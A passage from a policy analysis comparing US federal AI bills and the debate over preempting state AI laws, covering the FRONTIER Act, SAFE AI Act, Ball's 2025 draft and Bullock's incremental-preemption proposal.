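| Moratorium, House version | Senate removed it in 2025 | States barred, no federal rule | States barred, no federal rule | AI-specific state rules barred | AI-specific state rules barred |
| White House framework | Recommendations to Congress | States barred where the rule concerns development | As for incident reporting | Unduly burdensome rules barred | Unduly burdensome rules barred; general civil rights law kept |
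| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | One federal duty, state enforcement | One federal duty with audits, state enforcement | Training-data summaries end; marking becomes partly voluntary; chatbot notices stay | Left to states |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary published in November | Federal duty; stronger state laws stay | Federal duty without binding safety standards; stronger state laws stay | Left to states | Left to states |
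| MONITOR Act | Schiff introduced it on December 3 | Stronger state laws stay | Federal approval before release; stronger state laws stay | Left to states | Left to states |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal floor | Federal floor with standards set by government | Left to states | Left to states |
| Ball's proposal | Private draft from 2025 | Not among the preempted categories | Federal transparency duty | States barred for three years | States barred for three years |

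The June draft came closest to separating requirements by what states could learn from them. It put incident reports and frameworks under one rule and left states free to regulate how people use AI. It went wrong on marking AI-made images and video, where a common format matters most. Trahan's office said the federal standards agency would develop voluntary standards to replace part of California's mandate. A voluntary standard can give every company the same format, but it can't stop someone from choosing a tool that leaves no mark.

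It also would have ended California's duty to publish summaries of training data, on the ground that the duty applied to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. A size threshold would have met that objection while still requiring summaries from the largest companies.

The December bills are unlikely to simplify much paperwork. The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release and allow federal officials to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. No state has attempted anything similar, and few could staff it. But a federal floor on top of three state laws would mean more filings, unless the final text lets one report satisfy every government's requirements. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, so repealing any state duty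 before then would leave a gap.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

### Where the main positions divide

Much of the disagreement is about what should happen while Congress has no rule of its own. Rubenstein argues for keeping state authority, which rests on the states' general power to protect health and safety. On this view, anyone who wants to displace a state law should have to show what will protect people instead. The R Street Institute wants national rules because it objects to clashing definitions and the power of large states. Both objections are partly fair, but they support a federal rule much better than they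 support blocking state laws without one. Shared definitions would resolve the first objection, but a moratorium on state laws doesn't provide them.

Fu and Phillips-Robins's history supports Rubenstein's view on this point, since Congress has seldom preempted state law without a federal replacement. They add that working out the replacement often helps Congress see which state laws need to go. They acknowledge that their history shows what Congress has usually done, not that it was right. Airline deregulation was an exception, because Congress also barred states from filling the gap. Bullock accepts that precedent but thinks it is limited. Congress had decided after decades of experience that nobody should regulate fares, whereas most supporters of the moratorium promised federal AI rules later. Once the states were out of the way, Congress would have had less reason to write those rules.

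Bullock proposes that Congress preempt state law step by step, in narrow categories that match the federal rules it passes. If Congress enacted whistleblower protections and transparency duties for frontier developers, it could preempt the corresponding sections of SB 53 but not state laws on self-driving cars. His main argument is that nobody can divide authority over a new technology in advance. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, when power plants could serve customers only a few miles away. States took over from 1907, and in 1935 Congress took charge of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states, a division that few people in the 1880s could have worked out.

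Bullock concedes that under this approach some bad state laws will take effect before Congress removes them, and that early rules can create industry habits that are hard to change. He thinks a bad law strengthens the case against itself, as Colorado's did. Waiting works when companies can change course cheaply afterwards, but it would work badly for a rule that forced developers to publish secrets or rebuild a model. Congress has good reason to act before a rule like that takes effect.

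Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which would give large developers federal transparency duties somewhat stronger than the state laws of the time. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws in four categories: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Ball wants to avoid a "patchwork of precautionary AI regulations" and to rely more on ordinary liability, in which courts decide who pays after somebody is harmed. Bullock praises the draft for naming its categories and setting an end date, but considers the mental health category far too broad.

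The trade might have been the best way to win the seven or so Democratic votes a bill needed to overcome a filibuster in the 2025 Senate. But Ball calls the three years a national learning period, and the trade would bar nearly the opposite of what a learning period should. It would block requirements for hiring audits and chatbot notices, where comparing places can teach the most. It would also put at risk the nine companion-chatbot laws due to start in 2027, along with any chance of surveying people before and after they take effect. Courts would still produce evidence case by case, as Ball could reply, but lawsuits mostly reveal harms that somebody noticed, and job applicants seldom notice harm from hiring tools.

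In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, however, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a strong federal floor that leaves states free to go further, and for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. In its own principles, Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts narrow preemption under certain conditions and asks the government to check developers itself at first, because there is not yet a private market of qualified checkers. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who sponsors the SAFE AI Act, argues for a floor because it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

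Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress is most likely to act after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. The three existing frontier laws barely conflict, so they have not reached that point. Fu and Phillips-Robins also give another reason for Congress to step in, which is that some subjects need expertise only the federal government has. That reason already applies to the power to suspend a dangerous model. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would have lapsed after at most 45 days, and final orders would have needed renewal every 90 days. This power requires federal expertise, and an order from one state would either stop the model everywhere or achieve very little. Congress could create it without displacing any state reporting rule.
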